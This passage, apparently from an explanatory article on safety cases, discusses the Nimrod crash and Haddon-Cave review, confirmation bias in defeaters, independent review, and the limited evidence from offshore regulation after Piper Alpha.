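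The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that they had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. The Therac-25 also had a rare but deadly fault that was easy to miss because thousands of treatments had caused no harm.

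Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Supporters of safety cases argue that a written argument exposes mistakes that would stay hidden in a collection of test reports. The reviewer at the waterworks, for example, could challenge the claim of independence because somebody had written it down.

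Defeaters are a more direct answer to Leveson, but confirmation bias can affect them too. A team that wants its product approved can list weak objections and refute them all. Chen and colleagues still count this bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Who looks for the objections probably matters more. In the delivery vehicle example, the separate team found two failures, while the developers' own tests found none. But independence is not enough by itself. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ too.

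There is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and introduced other reforms, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone. A fairer test would compare similar installations with and without safety cases, but regulators usually impose the requirement on every operator at once.
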